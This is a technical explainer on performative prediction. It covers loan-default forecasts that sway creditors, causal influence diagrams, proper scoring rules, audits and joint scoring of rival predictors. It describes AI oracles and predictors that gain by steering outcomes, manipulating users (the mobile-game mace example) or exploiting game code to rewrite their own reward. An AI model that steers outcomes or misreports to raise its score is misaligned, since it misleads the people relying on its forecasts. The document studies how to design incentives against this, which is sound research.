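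A lender can also publish its forecasts but average the predictor's score only over similar firms whose forecasts stay private. The predictor would again report 0.3. The published forecasts would still affect defaults among the firms whose creditors saw them, but those defaults would no longer enter the score. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt et al.) applies the same reasoning to a question-answering system whose reward depends on what would have happened if nobody had read its answer. The actual state of the world no longer influences the reward, so the system has no incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies.

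The designer can therefore remove the incentive by cutting either the link from report to outcome or the link from outcome to score. Cutting the link from report to outcome usually means nobody can use the forecast. People can still use it if the designer cuts the other link instead, but the designer then needs some other label to score it against.

Drawing the creditors as a separate node adds detail to the last arrangement but doesn't change the result for default. The path now passes through the creditors' confidence, so the diagram admits an incentive on that confidence too. In the example, the report affects default only through creditors, so sending them a report of 1 again lowers the expected score to −0.5. If creditors learned of the forecast from a newspaper, the newspaper's coverage would also be on the path. Extra steps between the report and the outcome add variables on which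 the diagram admits an incentive, but they never remove the one on the outcome.

The list can also grow if the decision is which model to deploy. When loan applicants change their payment habits to suit the model, a path runs from the model through the applicants' features to the score, so the diagram admits an incentive to make applicants' behavior easier to predict.

### Value of control

A predictor could benefit from different labels even when it has no way of changing them. An earlier version of the theory counted this as an incentive. Everitt and colleagues, in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, defined an "intervention incentive" on X by asking whether the agent could do better if it chose the rule for X as well as its own policy. If g is a replacement rule for X, and π is the agent's policy, the condition is

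max over π and g of E[U] > max over π of E[U]

Decision analysts call the difference between the two sides the value of control. For the predictor trained on unread forecasts, the right-hand side is −0.21. If it could also decide which firms default, it could make them all survive, report 0 every time and score a perfect 0. Its value of control over default is therefore 0.21, even though it cannot control default.

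Carey and colleagues objected that this definition includes events the agent cannot bring about. Under it, a chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if none of its moves could cause it. They proposed the narrower definition to cover only variables that the agent can influence and that affect its utility.

A variable X can have positive value of control only if the diagram has a directed path from X to utility. The path need not begin at the decision, but it may pass through it, because X may supply useful information. Some information is useless, so we delete the links that carry it before looking for paths. Suppose the forecaster sees a firm's accounts and also a journalist's summary based solely on those accounts. The summary adds nothing to the accounts, so we delete the information link from the summary to the report. No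 directed path then leads from the summary to the score, and the forecaster would gain nothing from a better summary. The accounts may have positive value of control, because more accurate accounts could improve the forecast. But there is no instrumental control incentive on them, because the forecast cannot change accounts that came before it.

The broader concept is still useful when a diagram might be missing an arrow. In the 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues point out that if a diagram is read literally, an agent can do nothing about variables outside its reach, just as we can't weaken gravity even if we might wish to. But most diagrams are approximations. The paper's example is the video game Super Mario, in which people have found sequences of moves that make the game run arbitrary code. An agent could in principle use such a sequence to rewrite its own reward, and a diagram of the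 game as its designers intended it would leave out that influence.

The same could happen to a lender that believes its training forecasts are private. If an employee passes them to creditors while the scoring continues, the diagram gains an arrow from report to default and now admits an instrumental control incentive. Control over default already had positive value before the leak, which indicated that such a leak would matter.

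### Strength and direction

The path test gives only a yes-or-no answer. Everitt and colleagues describe this kind of graphical analysis as binary and leave measuring an agent's degree of influence to future work. Two lenders can therefore have identical diagrams even if one lender's predictions influence the outcome much more than the other's.

With the reaction curve f(p) = 0.1 + 0.4p, reporting 0 instead of the self-consistent 1/6 lowers the probability of default from 16.7% to 10%. If creditors were only a tenth as responsive, so that f(p) = 0.1 + 0.04p, the best report would be about 0.087 and the self-consistent one about 0.104. Reporting 0.087 instead of 0.104 would lower the probability of default only from 10.42% to 10.35%. The incentive exists in both cases, but in the second its effect is too small to worry most people.

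The arrows also don't show which way a forecaster will push the outcome. A firm in worse shape, with f(p) = 0.5 + 0.4p, has the same diagram as the healthier firm, where the best report calms creditors. But for this firm the best report is 1, which gives default a probability of 0.9 and again an expected score of −0.1. The forecaster benefits from making the outcome predictable, and here that means making default more likely.

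### Admitting an incentive without having one

A diagram can admit an incentive that is absent under the actual numbers, even when the report strongly affects the outcome. Let f(p) = 0.3 + 0.4p, so that creditors are as responsive as before but the firm is riskier. The best report is now 0.5, which is also self-consistent. A report of 0.5 misses by 0.5 whether or not the firm defaults, so it always scores −0.25. Sending creditors a different number while still scoring the report of 0.5 would change how often the firm defaults but not the score. There is therefore no instrumental control incentive, although the diagram contains the path.

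In other cases the incentive is present but doesn't distort the report. Suppose creditors ignore any forecast below 0.5, leaving the probability of default at 0.1, and panic at any higher forecast, raising it to 0.5. The best report is 0.1, which is accurate and has an expected score of −0.09. If the report stayed at 0.1 but creditors reacted as though it were 1, the expected score would fall to −0.41. This large difference counts as an instrumental control incentive, yet the forecaster publishes the same number as it would if creditors never reacted. The size of the gap in the formula therefore doesn't reliably show how much a forecaster will steer.

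The test of intention by Ward and colleagues gives a different result for this forecaster. If we hold the probability of default at 0.1 whatever the report, the forecaster still reports 0.1, so it did not intend to influence default. In their account, intention concerns the agent's reasons for choosing its policy, while an incentive concerns whether an optimal policy would "benefit (or suffer)" from controlling the variable through its decision. They prove that both have the same graphical criterion, so we cannot tell from the diagram alone whether a forecaster steers or only stands to lose if its readers panic.

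### Effects without an incentive

A forecast can change the outcome even when there is no incentive to change it. For example, when the lender publishes the forecast of 0.3 that was learned from unread forecasts, the default rate falls to 22%. Ward and colleagues illustrate such side effects with Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and so destroys Alice's car. Bob expected to destroy the car, but he would have lit the fire even if the car had been certain to burn anyway.

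Ties between reports can produce much larger effects. With f(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p, every report has an expected score of −0.25, but a report of 0 produces a default rate of 25% and a report of 1 produces a rate of 75%. There is no incentive here under Definition 17, because the inequality must hold for *every* optimal policy, and when the report is 0.5 the outcome makes no difference to the score. The score gives the forecaster no reason to prefer fewer or more defaults, so something else, perhaps an accident of training, will determine which report it makes.

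A forecaster with an incentive to influence one variable can also change another that it has no incentive to influence under the test. Suppose the lender scores forecasts against the firm's bond price, which implies a probability of default, and ignores whether the firm defaults. Creditors' confidence affects both the bond price and default. The test finds no incentive to influence default, because no path runs from default to the score. But a forecaster that influences confidence in order to move the bond price will change the default rate too. Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an incentive means little in practice if one variable can act as a proxy for another.

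*Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman) shows how the problem can defeat an attempt to remove an incentive. A mobile game chooses opponents for new players and earns money when they buy weapons. If the opponent uses a flashy, expensive mace, the player comes to overrate maces and buys one. The designers try to prevent this by rewarding the system for the purchases it predicts under the player's *original* ranking of weapons. But the player also learns how to fight with a mace by watching the opponent use one. The new ranking and the new skill always appear together in the data, so the system cannot determine which of them leads to the purchase. If its model attributes the purchase to skill, it will keep choosing opponents with maces, even though the diagram has no path through the ranking.

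In a reply to the post, one of the researchers behind the concept agreed that a system may still influence a variable even when it has no control incentive on it. They had added "instrumental" to the name to distinguish using a variable as a means from changing it as a side effect. This clarifies the definition but doesn't fully answer the objection. The system in Armstrong and Gorman's example could behave exactly as if it were manipulating the ranking, so the distinction may not help a designer who wants to protect the player.

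The single-decision test can also fail when another rule in the diagram adapts, as Kenton and colleagues warned. In actor-critic reinforcement learning, an actor chooses actions, and a critic learns to predict how much reward they will bring. The actor trains on those predictions. A diagram of one round has no path from the actor's action through the state of the world to the critic's prediction, so the test finds no incentive to control the state. But *Incentives from a causal perspective* notes that the actor behaves as if it were trying to control the state, because the critic learned from real rewards.

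This could happen if a lender trained a second model to grade forecasts, using the scores that past forecasts received. In the firm-default example, that model would learn to predict an average score of −0.1 for a report of 0 and about −0.14 for the self-consistent report of 1/6. A forecaster trained on these grades would learn to report 0, even though no arrow runs from default to its grade.

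## What a predictor scored on the real outcome will report

Suppose creditors read a forecast of whether a firm will default, and the lender later scores that forecast against what happens. The forecaster's best report is then a default probability of 0 rather than the self-consistent 1/6, even though the forecaster knows that one in ten such firms will fail.

Substituting the reaction curve q = 0.1 + 0.4p into the expected Brier score, −(p − q)² − q(1 − q), gives

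expected score = −(0.1 + 0.2p + 0.2p²)

Both terms containing p grow as the report rises, so the lowest possible report is best. The table divides the expected loss into the part due to inaccuracy and the part that would remain even if the report were accurate.

| Report p | True probability f(p) | Loss from inaccuracy, (p − f(p))² | Loss from uncertainty, f(p)(1 − f(p)) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
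| 0 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.090 | −0.100 |
| 1/6 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.139 | −0.139 |
| 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.006 | 0.172 | −0.178 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.040 | 0.210 | −0.250 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 | −0.500 |

Changing the report from 1/6 to 0 adds 0.010 of loss from inaccuracy but removes 0.049 of loss from uncertainty, because a firm with a 10% chance of default is easier to predict than one with a 17% chance.

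Announcing certain survival raises the chance of survival from 70% with no forecast to 90%, so the forecast is not a self-fulfilling prophecy. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) write in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that they knew of no earlier work on whether an AI oracle would have an incentive to give self-consistent answers. Most earlier work had tried to stop the oracle from influencing the outcome.

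### Accuracy and predictability

To see why the forecaster leaves 1/6, we can ask how its expected score changes as it raises the report slightly. The rate of change is

2(f(p) − p) + f′(p)(2p − 1)

where f′(p) is the slope of the reaction curve, 0.4 in the example. The part 2(f(p) − p) is the reward for accuracy. It pulls the report towards the true probability and vanishes at a self-consistent report.

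The term f′(p)(2p − 1) is the reward for steering. The factor 2p − 1 is how much more a forecaster that has reported p scores if the firm defaults than if it survives. A forecaster that reports 1/6, for instance, scores −0.03 if the firm survives and −0.69 if it defaults. It therefore gains from anything that makes survival more likely, including lowering its report.

At a report of 1/6, the accuracy part is zero and the steering part is −0.27, so the forecaster does better by reporting a lower probability. At 0, the accuracy part is +0.2 and the steering part is −0.4. The total is still negative, so the forecaster reports 0, the lowest probability possible.

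Steering makes the report more extreme than the truth when a higher forecast raises the probability of the event, as it does here, and less extreme when a higher forecast lowers it. For the firm whose owners put in more money after a pessimistic forecast, f(p) = 0.5 − 0.4p. The forecaster does best by reporting 0.39 rather than the self-consistent 0.36, because overstating the risk reduces it, in this case to 0.34.

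### Performative risk, optimum and stability

The reports 0 and 1/6 are instances of two general solutions. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) defined both in the original *Performative Prediction* paper, three years before Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey of the field. Their definitions concern whole models. They gave the name "performative risk" to Risk(θ, D(θ)), the deployed model's average loss on the data it produces. If ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's loss on a single case Z, this is

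PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A performative optimum is a model with the lowest performative risk:

θ_PO = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A performatively stable model satisfies a different condition:

θ_PS = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_PS)

"Argmin" means the value that makes the expression smallest. We find the optimum by judging each candidate model on the data it would produce, but we check whether a model is stable by judging every candidate on the data from that one model.

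For the single firm, θ is the report p, and the performative risk is 0.1 + 0.2p + 0.2p², which is lowest at the performative optimum, p = 0. The performatively stable report is 1/6, because no other report scores better when the probability of default stays at 1/6. More generally, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the performatively stable reports under a strictly proper score are exactly the self-consistent ones.

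Perdomo and colleagues point out that D(θ) can be read as the result of an intervention that sets the parameters to θ. The performative optimum is therefore the optimal decision in an influence diagram that keeps the path from report to default to score. The stable report is optimal in a diagram without the arrow from report to default, if the probability of default in that diagram is set to the value the report would have caused.

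Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk of a new model into "learning" and "steering". Let φ be the model in use now. Then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The term outside the brackets is the new model's loss under current conditions, and the bracket is the change in that loss once the world reacts. Suppose the lender currently publishes 1/6 and considers switching to 0. If the probability of default stayed at 1/6, reporting 0 would have a loss of 0.167, which is worse than the present 0.139. Creditors then react to the new report and the loss falls by 0.067 to 0.1, so all of the gain over the present loss comes from steering.

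The two solutions also leave the lender with different evidence. If it publishes 1/6, a sixth of its firms default, and it finds nothing in its records to suggest that another report would have scored better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason. If it publishes 0, a tenth of its firms default, so it can see from its records that the forecast is wrong. But to confirm that 0 scores best, it would have to know how creditors react to reports it has never published.

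A trained system's report depends on the search that produced the system. The lender that experiments can find 0, while the lender that refits yearly settles at 1/6.

A best report can exist even when no report would be accurate. Perdomo and colleagues analyse a reaction like the government's rescue rule and find that the performative optimum is 0.5. In the rescue case, reporting 0.5 triggers the rescue and scores −0.25. Higher reports score worse because they are further from the outcome. Reports below 0.5 lead to certain default and also score worse.

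### Whether the optimum is a good target

In much of this literature, the designer wants a low performative risk. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) notes that people use losses in performative prediction to encourage favourable outcomes as well as accurate predictions. By that standard, the report of 0 does well, since no other published forecast would produce a default rate as low as 10%.

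The Brier score does not reward survival, and for the weaker firm, announcing certain default scored better. A designer who wants fewer defaults could penalise them in the loss instead of relying on the accuracy score to reduce them.

Exaggeration also makes a report less useful to readers. Oesterheld and colleagues use self-consistency as their standard of honesty because a reader can draw no useful conclusion from a report p unless the gap between p and f(p) is limited. Fybish and Susnjak describe a related dispute between an "appraisal view", on which performativity can be beneficial, and a "mitigation view", on which it should be counteracted. They cite Khosrowi's argument that neither is satisfactory, because the appraisal view may let values shape a model in ways that damage its credibility and the mitigation view may give up real benefits.

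The calculation also depends on the lender's credibility, because it takes the reaction curve as fixed. Creditors who watched a tenth of the "certain" survivors fail would probably start to discount the lender's forecasts, which would change the curve. The report of 0 is best as long as creditors keep reacting as they did at first.

### Why another proper score does not solve the problem

Oesterheld and colleagues show that every strictly proper score has the same weakness as the Brier score. In their set-up, an expert, human or AI, reports probabilities for a finite set of outcomes. The expert knows the reaction curve, but the person who commissions the forecast does not. After reporting p, the expert has belief f(p), and it chooses the report with the highest expected score.

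Their theorem shows that for any strictly proper score and any report p* that gives every outcome some chance, there is a reaction curve under which p* is the only self-consistent report but another report has a higher expected score. The curve's slope can be below 1 everywhere, so that the world dampens changes in the forecast instead of amplifying them.

Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest report when the true probability is p. The proof uses the standard fact that G is strictly convex for any strictly proper score, meaning that its graph curves upwards. For the Brier score, G(p) = −p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0 and p = 1, so honest forecasters score better on events whose outcome is nearly certain. Under any strictly proper score, some honest report p′ has a higher expected score than p*.

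If every forecast comes true, so that f(p) = p, then reporting p′ has a higher expected score than reporting p*, because both reports are accurate and G(p′) is higher. Suppose instead that f differs slightly from this, so that the true probability always lies a small fraction of the way from the report towards p*. Then only p* is self-consistent. But the expected score of p′ changes only slightly, so it is still higher than that of p* if the change in f is small enough.

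Suppose the predictor is scored with the Brier score, p* = 0.3, and the tilt is one tenth, which gives f(p) = 0.03 + 0.9p. The honest report of 0.3 scores −0.21. A report of 0.05 makes the true probability 0.075 and scores −0.07.

This construction may be unusual, because it describes a world that does almost exactly what the forecaster announces. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore also consider reaction curves drawn at random. They prove that, with probability 1, no report strictly between the extremes is both optimal and self-consistent. The result requires the score and the curves to be smooth, and the curves' values and slopes to vary without concentrating on particular numbers.

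The rate of change given earlier shows why. At a self-consistent report the accuracy part is zero, so the report can be optimal only if the steering part is also zero. This happens only if the reaction curve is flat at that point or the forecaster has no stake in the outcome, which under the Brier score means a report of exactly 0.5. A randomly drawn smooth curve almost never meets either condition.

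Real reaction curves may meet these conditions more often. If creditors ignore every forecast below some threshold, the curve is flat there, and an accurate report in that range can be optimal, as it was for the creditors who panicked only at 0.5. Rating thresholds and fixed intervention rules could have the same effect. "Almost never" applies to the family of curves in the theorem, and it's an open question how closely the reactions of creditors or voters resemble that family. The theorem also doesn't give the size of the error.

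Making forecasts conditional gives the forecaster a correct answer to report, but *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* proves that the usual proper scores generally fail to elicit it.

Scoring a forecaster on the real outcome can reward a false forecast, as a made-up case shows. Suppose the government asks for a firm's probability of default with and without state aid, then chooses the option with the lower forecast. The true probabilities are 0.4 with aid and 0.95 without. Honest forecasts lead to aid and an expected score of −0.24. If the forecaster instead reports 0.99 with aid and 0.95 without, the government withholds aid, and the expected score rises to about −0.05. Because the firm never receives aid, the forecast of 0.99 is never tested.

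### How large the error can be

If the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, the rewards for accuracy and steering must cancel there. For the Brier score this gives

p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − ½)

The error is therefore the slope of the reaction curve multiplied by the report's distance from one half. Since that distance is at most one half, the error is at most half the slope. If the best report is 0 or 1, the error can be smaller than the formula gives but not larger.

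Oesterheld and colleagues prove a version of this bound for any smooth strictly proper score and any number of outcomes. For a yes-or-no event, the limit is the slope multiplied by the forecaster's stake in the outcome, divided by the rate at which that stake changes with the report. For the logarithmic score, the limit is about 0.22 times the slope, less than half the Brier limit. They also construct unusual scores that lower the limit further for yes-or-no events.

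In the firm-default example, the best report under the logarithmic score is about 0.062. That report makes the true probability of default 0.125, so the error is about 6 percentage points instead of 10. A forecaster scored this way would never report 0, because its score would be minus infinity if the firm defaulted.

The next table returns to the Brier score and varies how strongly creditors react, with f(p) = 0.1 + αp.

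| Slope α | Self-consistent report | Best report | True probability after it | Error | Limit α/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.104 | 0.087 | 0.103 | 0.017 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.111 | 0.063 | 0.106 | 0.044 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 or 1 | 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Halving creditors' responsiveness, from a slope of 0.4 to 0.2, doesn't reduce the error. So fairly weak influence can cause a large misreport, although the error becomes small once the slope is close to zero.

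In the row for a slope of 0.8, the self-consistent report is 0.5, which scores −0.25, the worst expected score of any report. Announcing certain survival and announcing certain default both score −0.1, even though the first leads to a default rate of 10% and the second to one of 90%. Perdomo (2025) proves more generally that a predictor can match outcomes on average across every group one might check and still have the highest possible performative risk.

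Perdomo and colleagues had already shown that performative risk can be concave (curved downwards) even when the loss function is well behaved. In the example, this happens whenever the slope exceeds one half. The best report is then always 0 or 1, and a search that proceeds by small improvements may stop at the wrong one.

The distance between the best report and the self-consistent one can be larger than the error. Let p be the best report and p* the self-consistent one. The distance from p to p* is at most the distance from p to f(p) plus the distance from f(p) to p*. If the slope never exceeds L, the distance from f(p) to p* is at most L times the distance from p to p*. Rearranging gives

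|p − p*| ≤ |p − f(p)| / (1 − L)

In the main example the right-hand side is 0.1/0.6 = 1/6, which is exactly the distance between 0 and 1/6. Perdomo and colleagues had earlier bounded the corresponding distance between models. Their result also shows that optimal and stable models are close together if the data depend only weakly on the model and the loss has enough curvature.

As L approaches 1, this limit stops being useful. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a curve that starts at 0.024, rises with a slope of 0.97 until it reaches 0.8, and then stays there. Its only self-consistent report is 0.8, which has a Brier score of −0.16. Reporting 0 scores better, at −0.024, because the event then has a probability of 2.4%. That report is wrong by less than 3 percentage points, but choosing it over 0.8 makes the event rare instead of likely. A forecaster with a good record of accuracy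 may therefore still be steering outcomes a great deal.

### Simulated errors

Oesterheld and colleagues ran simulations to see how often the errors come close to these limits. For yes-or-no events, they used straight reaction curves with slopes between 0 and 1 and varied the self-consistent report. Up to a slope of one half, the largest errors reached the theoretical limit under both the Brier and the logarithmic scores. At higher slopes they shrank, because the outcome follows the report more closely and the report must stay between 0 and 1.

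They then drew 1,000 random reaction functions for events with five possible outcomes, using the Brier score. They stopped 52 runs that took longer than two minutes, which left 948. They measured the error in each run as the straight-line distance between the five reported probabilities and the five true ones. An error of 0.1 could mean that the forecaster overstated one outcome's probability by about 7 percentage points and understated another's by the same amount.

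The average error was 0.100 and the median was 0.076. The middle half of the runs had errors between 0.042 and 0.138. The average distance from the self-consistent report was 0.152. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that errors greater than 5–10% are common in this setting.

These figures probably overstate the errors to expect from most real forecasts. The random functions gave the forecaster a lot of influence. At its strongest, this influence moved the true probabilities by, on average, a little over half the change in the report. Few published forecasts have that much influence on what they predict. The functions were also all linear, and the simulated expert knew them exactly. Oesterheld and colleagues describe the results as an initial estimate from a toy model.

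The error tended to be larger when the reaction was stronger, but only weakly (correlation 0.31). It was related somewhat more strongly to how far the self-consistent report lay from giving all five outcomes equal probability (correlation 0.41). An upper bound based on the slope alone exceeded the actual error by 0.40 on average. Including the position of the published report reduced this excess to 0.06, but the tighter bound can be calculated only after the forecaster has reported.

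## Changing the score while leaving the outcome open to influence

A lender usually cannot change how strongly creditors react to a forecast, but it can change how it scores the forecaster. For a yes-or-no event, the error is at most the slope times the stake, divided by the stake's rate of change. A score that keeps the stake small relative to that rate lowers this limit, even if creditors read the report before the scored default.

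### An exponential score for yes-or-no events

Oesterheld and colleagues lower the limit with a score whose stake is e^(Kp), where K is a positive number that the designer chooses. The stake's rate of change is K times the stake, so the stake divided by its rate of change is 1/K at every report. The error is therefore at most the slope divided by K.

The stake is the slope of G(p), the expected score of an honest report, so the designer needs G(p) = e^(Kp)/K. This curve is strictly convex, which makes the score strictly proper. The forecaster receives

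e^(Kp) × (1/K + 1 − p) if the firm defaults

e^(Kp) × (1/K − p) if it survives

With the reaction curve f(p) = 0.1 + 0.4p, the expected score is highest at p = 1/6 + 2/(3K). If K is 10, the forecaster reports 0.233 and the firm defaults with probability 0.193, so the error is 4 percentage points. If K is 40, the forecaster reports 0.183 and the firm defaults with probability 0.173, so the error is 1 point. With the Brier score, the forecaster reported 0 and the error was 10 points.

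The report is now too high, because under this score the forecaster always does better if the firm defaults. A designer who dislikes that can replace e^(Kp) with e^(−Kp), so that the forecaster always does better if the firm survives. With K = 40, the report is then 0.15 and the true probability is 0.16.

To choose K, the designer needs to know only an upper limit on the slope, not the whole reaction curve. If the designer sets K to 40 and creditors turn out to be twice as responsive as expected, the upper limit on the error rises from 1 point to 2. When the slope is below 1, the designer can also bring the report as close as they like to the self-consistent one by making K large enough.

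The drawback is that this score rewards accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. With K at 40, a misreport of a given size lowers the expected score nearly 800 times as much when the true probability is 2/3 as when it is 1/2, and about 600,000 times as much at 1/2 as at 1/6, where the firm's self-consistent report lies. The forecaster therefore has almost no incentive to predict this firm's risk accurately. The mirror-image score would provide that incentive but weaken it for firms at high risk. Oesterheld and colleagues expect a model trained on the exponential score to predict much worse near 1/2 than near 2/3, and consider it unrealistic to pay a human expert millions of dollars in one range and a few cents in the other.

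They also prove that no other score can avoid this problem if the accuracy guarantee is tight enough. To keep the error small everywhere, the stake has to grow by at least a certain percentage with each step in the report, so it grows exponentially. Suppose the slope can be as high as 0.4 and the designer wants errors below 0.1 percentage points. Their formula then implies that, for true probabilities between 1/4 and 3/4, the penalty for some misreports must be over three million times the penalty for others of the same size. For errors of up to 1 percentage point, however, the formula gives a ratio below 1, so it doesn't rule out a gentler score that achieves moderate accuracy.

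### Why three outcomes are harder

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when there are three outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small for every reaction of a given strength.

Suppose the firm may repay on time, restructure its debts or default. With no misreporting, the probabilities are 60%, 20% and 20%. Each percentage point that the report moves from default to restructuring calms creditors, which raises the probability of repayment by 0.4 points and lowers the probabilities of the other two outcomes by 0.2 points each. Under the Brier score, the forecaster does best by reporting 63.6%, 27.3% and 9.1%. The actual probabilities are then 63.6%, 18.2% and 18.2%. The forecaster reports half the actual risk of default because doing so makes repayment, already the most likely outcome, more likely.

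For a yes-or-no event, the designer could prevent this by making the stake change quickly. With three outcomes, each report is a point in a triangle, and the expected score of an honest report is the height of a surface above that point. Contour lines join reports of equal height. In the example, moving probability from default to restructuring is a step along a contour, while making repayment more likely is a step uphill. A small misreport along a contour lowers the expected score only slightly unless the contour bends sharply. The designer would therefore need contours that bend sharply everywhere, but a contour that surrounds a sizeable part of the triangle must have some gentle stretches. The proof uses one of these stretches to construct a reaction in which misreporting along it moves the true probabilities uphill.

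When the reaction is weak, the unavoidable error is at least proportional to the reaction's strength. But the lower bound from the proof is small. At a slope of 0.4, it is about 0.005 in straight-line distance between the reported and true probabilities. The proof shows that perfect accuracy is impossible for some reactions, but not how well a carefully chosen score could do on typical ones.

### Audits

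A lender can also investigate how a forecaster arrived at its figure and fine it for misreporting. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds such audits to two models of a yes-or-no event. In the "drift" model, the forecast pulls the event's probability from a starting value part of the way towards the reported value. The loan-default example fits this model, with a starting value of 1/6 and a pull of 0.4. In the "reversion" model, confident forecasts push the probability towards one half. For example, a candidate's supporters may stay at home because a forecast makes victory look nearly certain.

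The further the report is from the starting value, the more likely an audit is to expose it. Suppose that the chance of exposure is the squared distance and the fine is c. Chan's formula for the best report under the Brier score then gives, for the firm,

p = 1/6 − 0.267/(2c + 0.4), or 0 if this is negative

Fines of up to 0.6 leave the report at 0. A fine of 5 raises it to 0.141 and a fine of 50 to 0.164, although the worst possible Brier score is only −1.

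No finite fine raises the report all the way to 1/6. An audit rarely exposes a very small misreport, so the expected fine barely changes near the honest report, while the reward for steering stays the same. Chan proves that every strictly proper score fails this way in both models unless the starting value is 0, 1/2 or 1.

Chan's solution is to pay the forecaster a fixed amount and keep the audit. The report then affects only the expected fine, which is lowest at the starting value, so any positive fine is enough. This is like paying an expert a salary and penalising dishonesty. The fixed payment also removes the arrow from default to score, provided the auditor doesn't use the firm's default to judge whether the forecast was honest.

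The auditor needs another way to find the right probability, and Chan acknowledges that an inaccurate forecast may look as plausible as the true one. Chan also says it is unclear how to impose an audit cost on an algorithm. Moreover, the starting value is not always an accurate forecast. In the reversion model, if the starting value is 0.9 and the forecaster reports it, the event's probability falls to 0.64, so the salary and audit would reward a forecast that publication makes wrong. The self-consistent report is about 0.78.

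### Scoring predictors against each other

Many forecasts affect the outcome mainly by changing somebody's decision. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients with a predicted risk of death above 70%. For one type of patient, the true risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. The best-scoring forecast is 70%, because it is the closest forecast to 90% that doesn't trigger the extra care.

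The unit could instead ask for a forecast for each option. But the predictor can then exaggerate an option's risk to prevent anyone from choosing it, as with the government that asked for forecasts with and without state aid. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that if a single predictor advises a decision-maker who always takes the option with the best forecast, no symmetric score can guarantee that this option is truly the best. A symmetric score treats all outcomes alike, so the designer does not have to state which ones are good.

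Hudson discusses two earlier ways around the result. The decision-maker can choose at random, giving every option some chance, but then it must sometimes take a terrible one. It can also reward the predictor for better outcomes, but this requires a measure of how good each outcome is.

Hudson keeps the symmetric score and adds a second predictor. Each predictor's joint score is its own score minus the other's, or minus the others' average if there are more than two predictors. In the state-aid case, a single predictor gained by reporting a 0.99 probability of default with aid, when the true probability was 0.4, because the government then withheld aid. If two predictors both make this false report, they receive the same score and each has a joint score of 0, as they would if both reported honestly, so they gain nothing by steering the government.

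The lie is also unstable if the government believes the more favourable forecast for each option. Either predictor can switch to the true figure of 0.4, and the government will then grant aid. The honest predictor's expected score is then −0.24 and the other's is −0.59, so the honest predictor receives a joint score of 0.35. If the government believed the less favourable forecast, one predictor's lie would be enough to stop the aid, and the other could not raise its score by correcting it.

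Hudson proves that when two or more equally informed predictors are scored jointly in this way and the decision-maker believes the favourable forecasts, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no predictor can gain by changing its report alone. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the best option and the forecasts for that option are honest. With two predictors, averaging their forecasts also works if the decision-maker's preferences meet a standard consistency condition. Hudson also proves that among symmetric scores, only zero-sum ones, in which one predictor's gain is always another's loss, can achieve this, so this kind of honesty is unlikely to arise by accident.

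The guarantee is weaker for options the decision-maker doesn't take. Their forecasts are never tested, so predictors have no incentive to misreport them but may have no incentive to make them accurate either. The decision-maker can get honest forecasts for some of these options by choosing at random among the ones it finds acceptable, without risking a disastrous one.

A predictor can also steer the outcome when the options are loosely described. If "state aid" could mean a loan or a guarantee, the forecast might still influence which one the government provides. Describing the options more precisely creates more of them, but Hudson shows that the decision-maker can find the best one by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about ten comparisons for a thousand options.

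### The same cancellation in the default example

Hudson's theorems concern conditional forecasts, but the cancellation also works for a single published probability. Suppose two forecasters each report a probability of default, the lender publishes the average, and each forecaster's score is its own Brier score minus the other's. The loss due to the event's uncertainty is the same for both, so it cancels in the difference, which removes the reward for making default easier to predict.

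If both forecasters report 0, the default rate is 10% and each has a joint score of 0. One of them can then gain 0.017 by switching to 1/6. If both report 1/6, a forecaster who switches to 0 loses 0.017. The only equilibrium is for both to report 1/6.

The diagram still contains the path from each report through default to each score, so the graphical test still indicates an incentive. With the rival's report fixed at 1/6, however, the forecaster's best report is also 1/6. Both then receive a penalty of 0.69 if there is a default, and the difference between their scores is 0 under either default or survival. Since default doesn't change the joint score, there is no instrumental control incentive. The graphical test cannot detect this because a graph can show that default affects the score, but not that two effects are equal and opposite.

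| Scoring method | Best or equilibrium report | Resulting probability of default | Path through default? | Incentive on default? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0 | 0.10 | Yes | Yes |
| Exponential score, K = 40 | 0.183 | 0.173 | Yes | Yes |
| Brier score with an audit fine of 5 | 0.141 | 0.156 | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed pay with an audit | 1/6 | 1/6 | No | No |
| Joint Brier score | 1/6 | 1/6 | Yes | No |

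The exponential score leaves the formal incentive in place and only limits how far that incentive distorts the report. A designer who used only the graphical test would reject both the exponential and the joint score, and could not distinguish them from the Brier score.

### Experiments with joint scores

Hudson tested joint scoring in a simulation with eight possible actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the context. A neural network with random weights determined the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker with random preferences was more likely to take actions whose forecasts it preferred. The training signal included the effect of the forecasts on the chosen action, so a predictor could learn to influence that choice.

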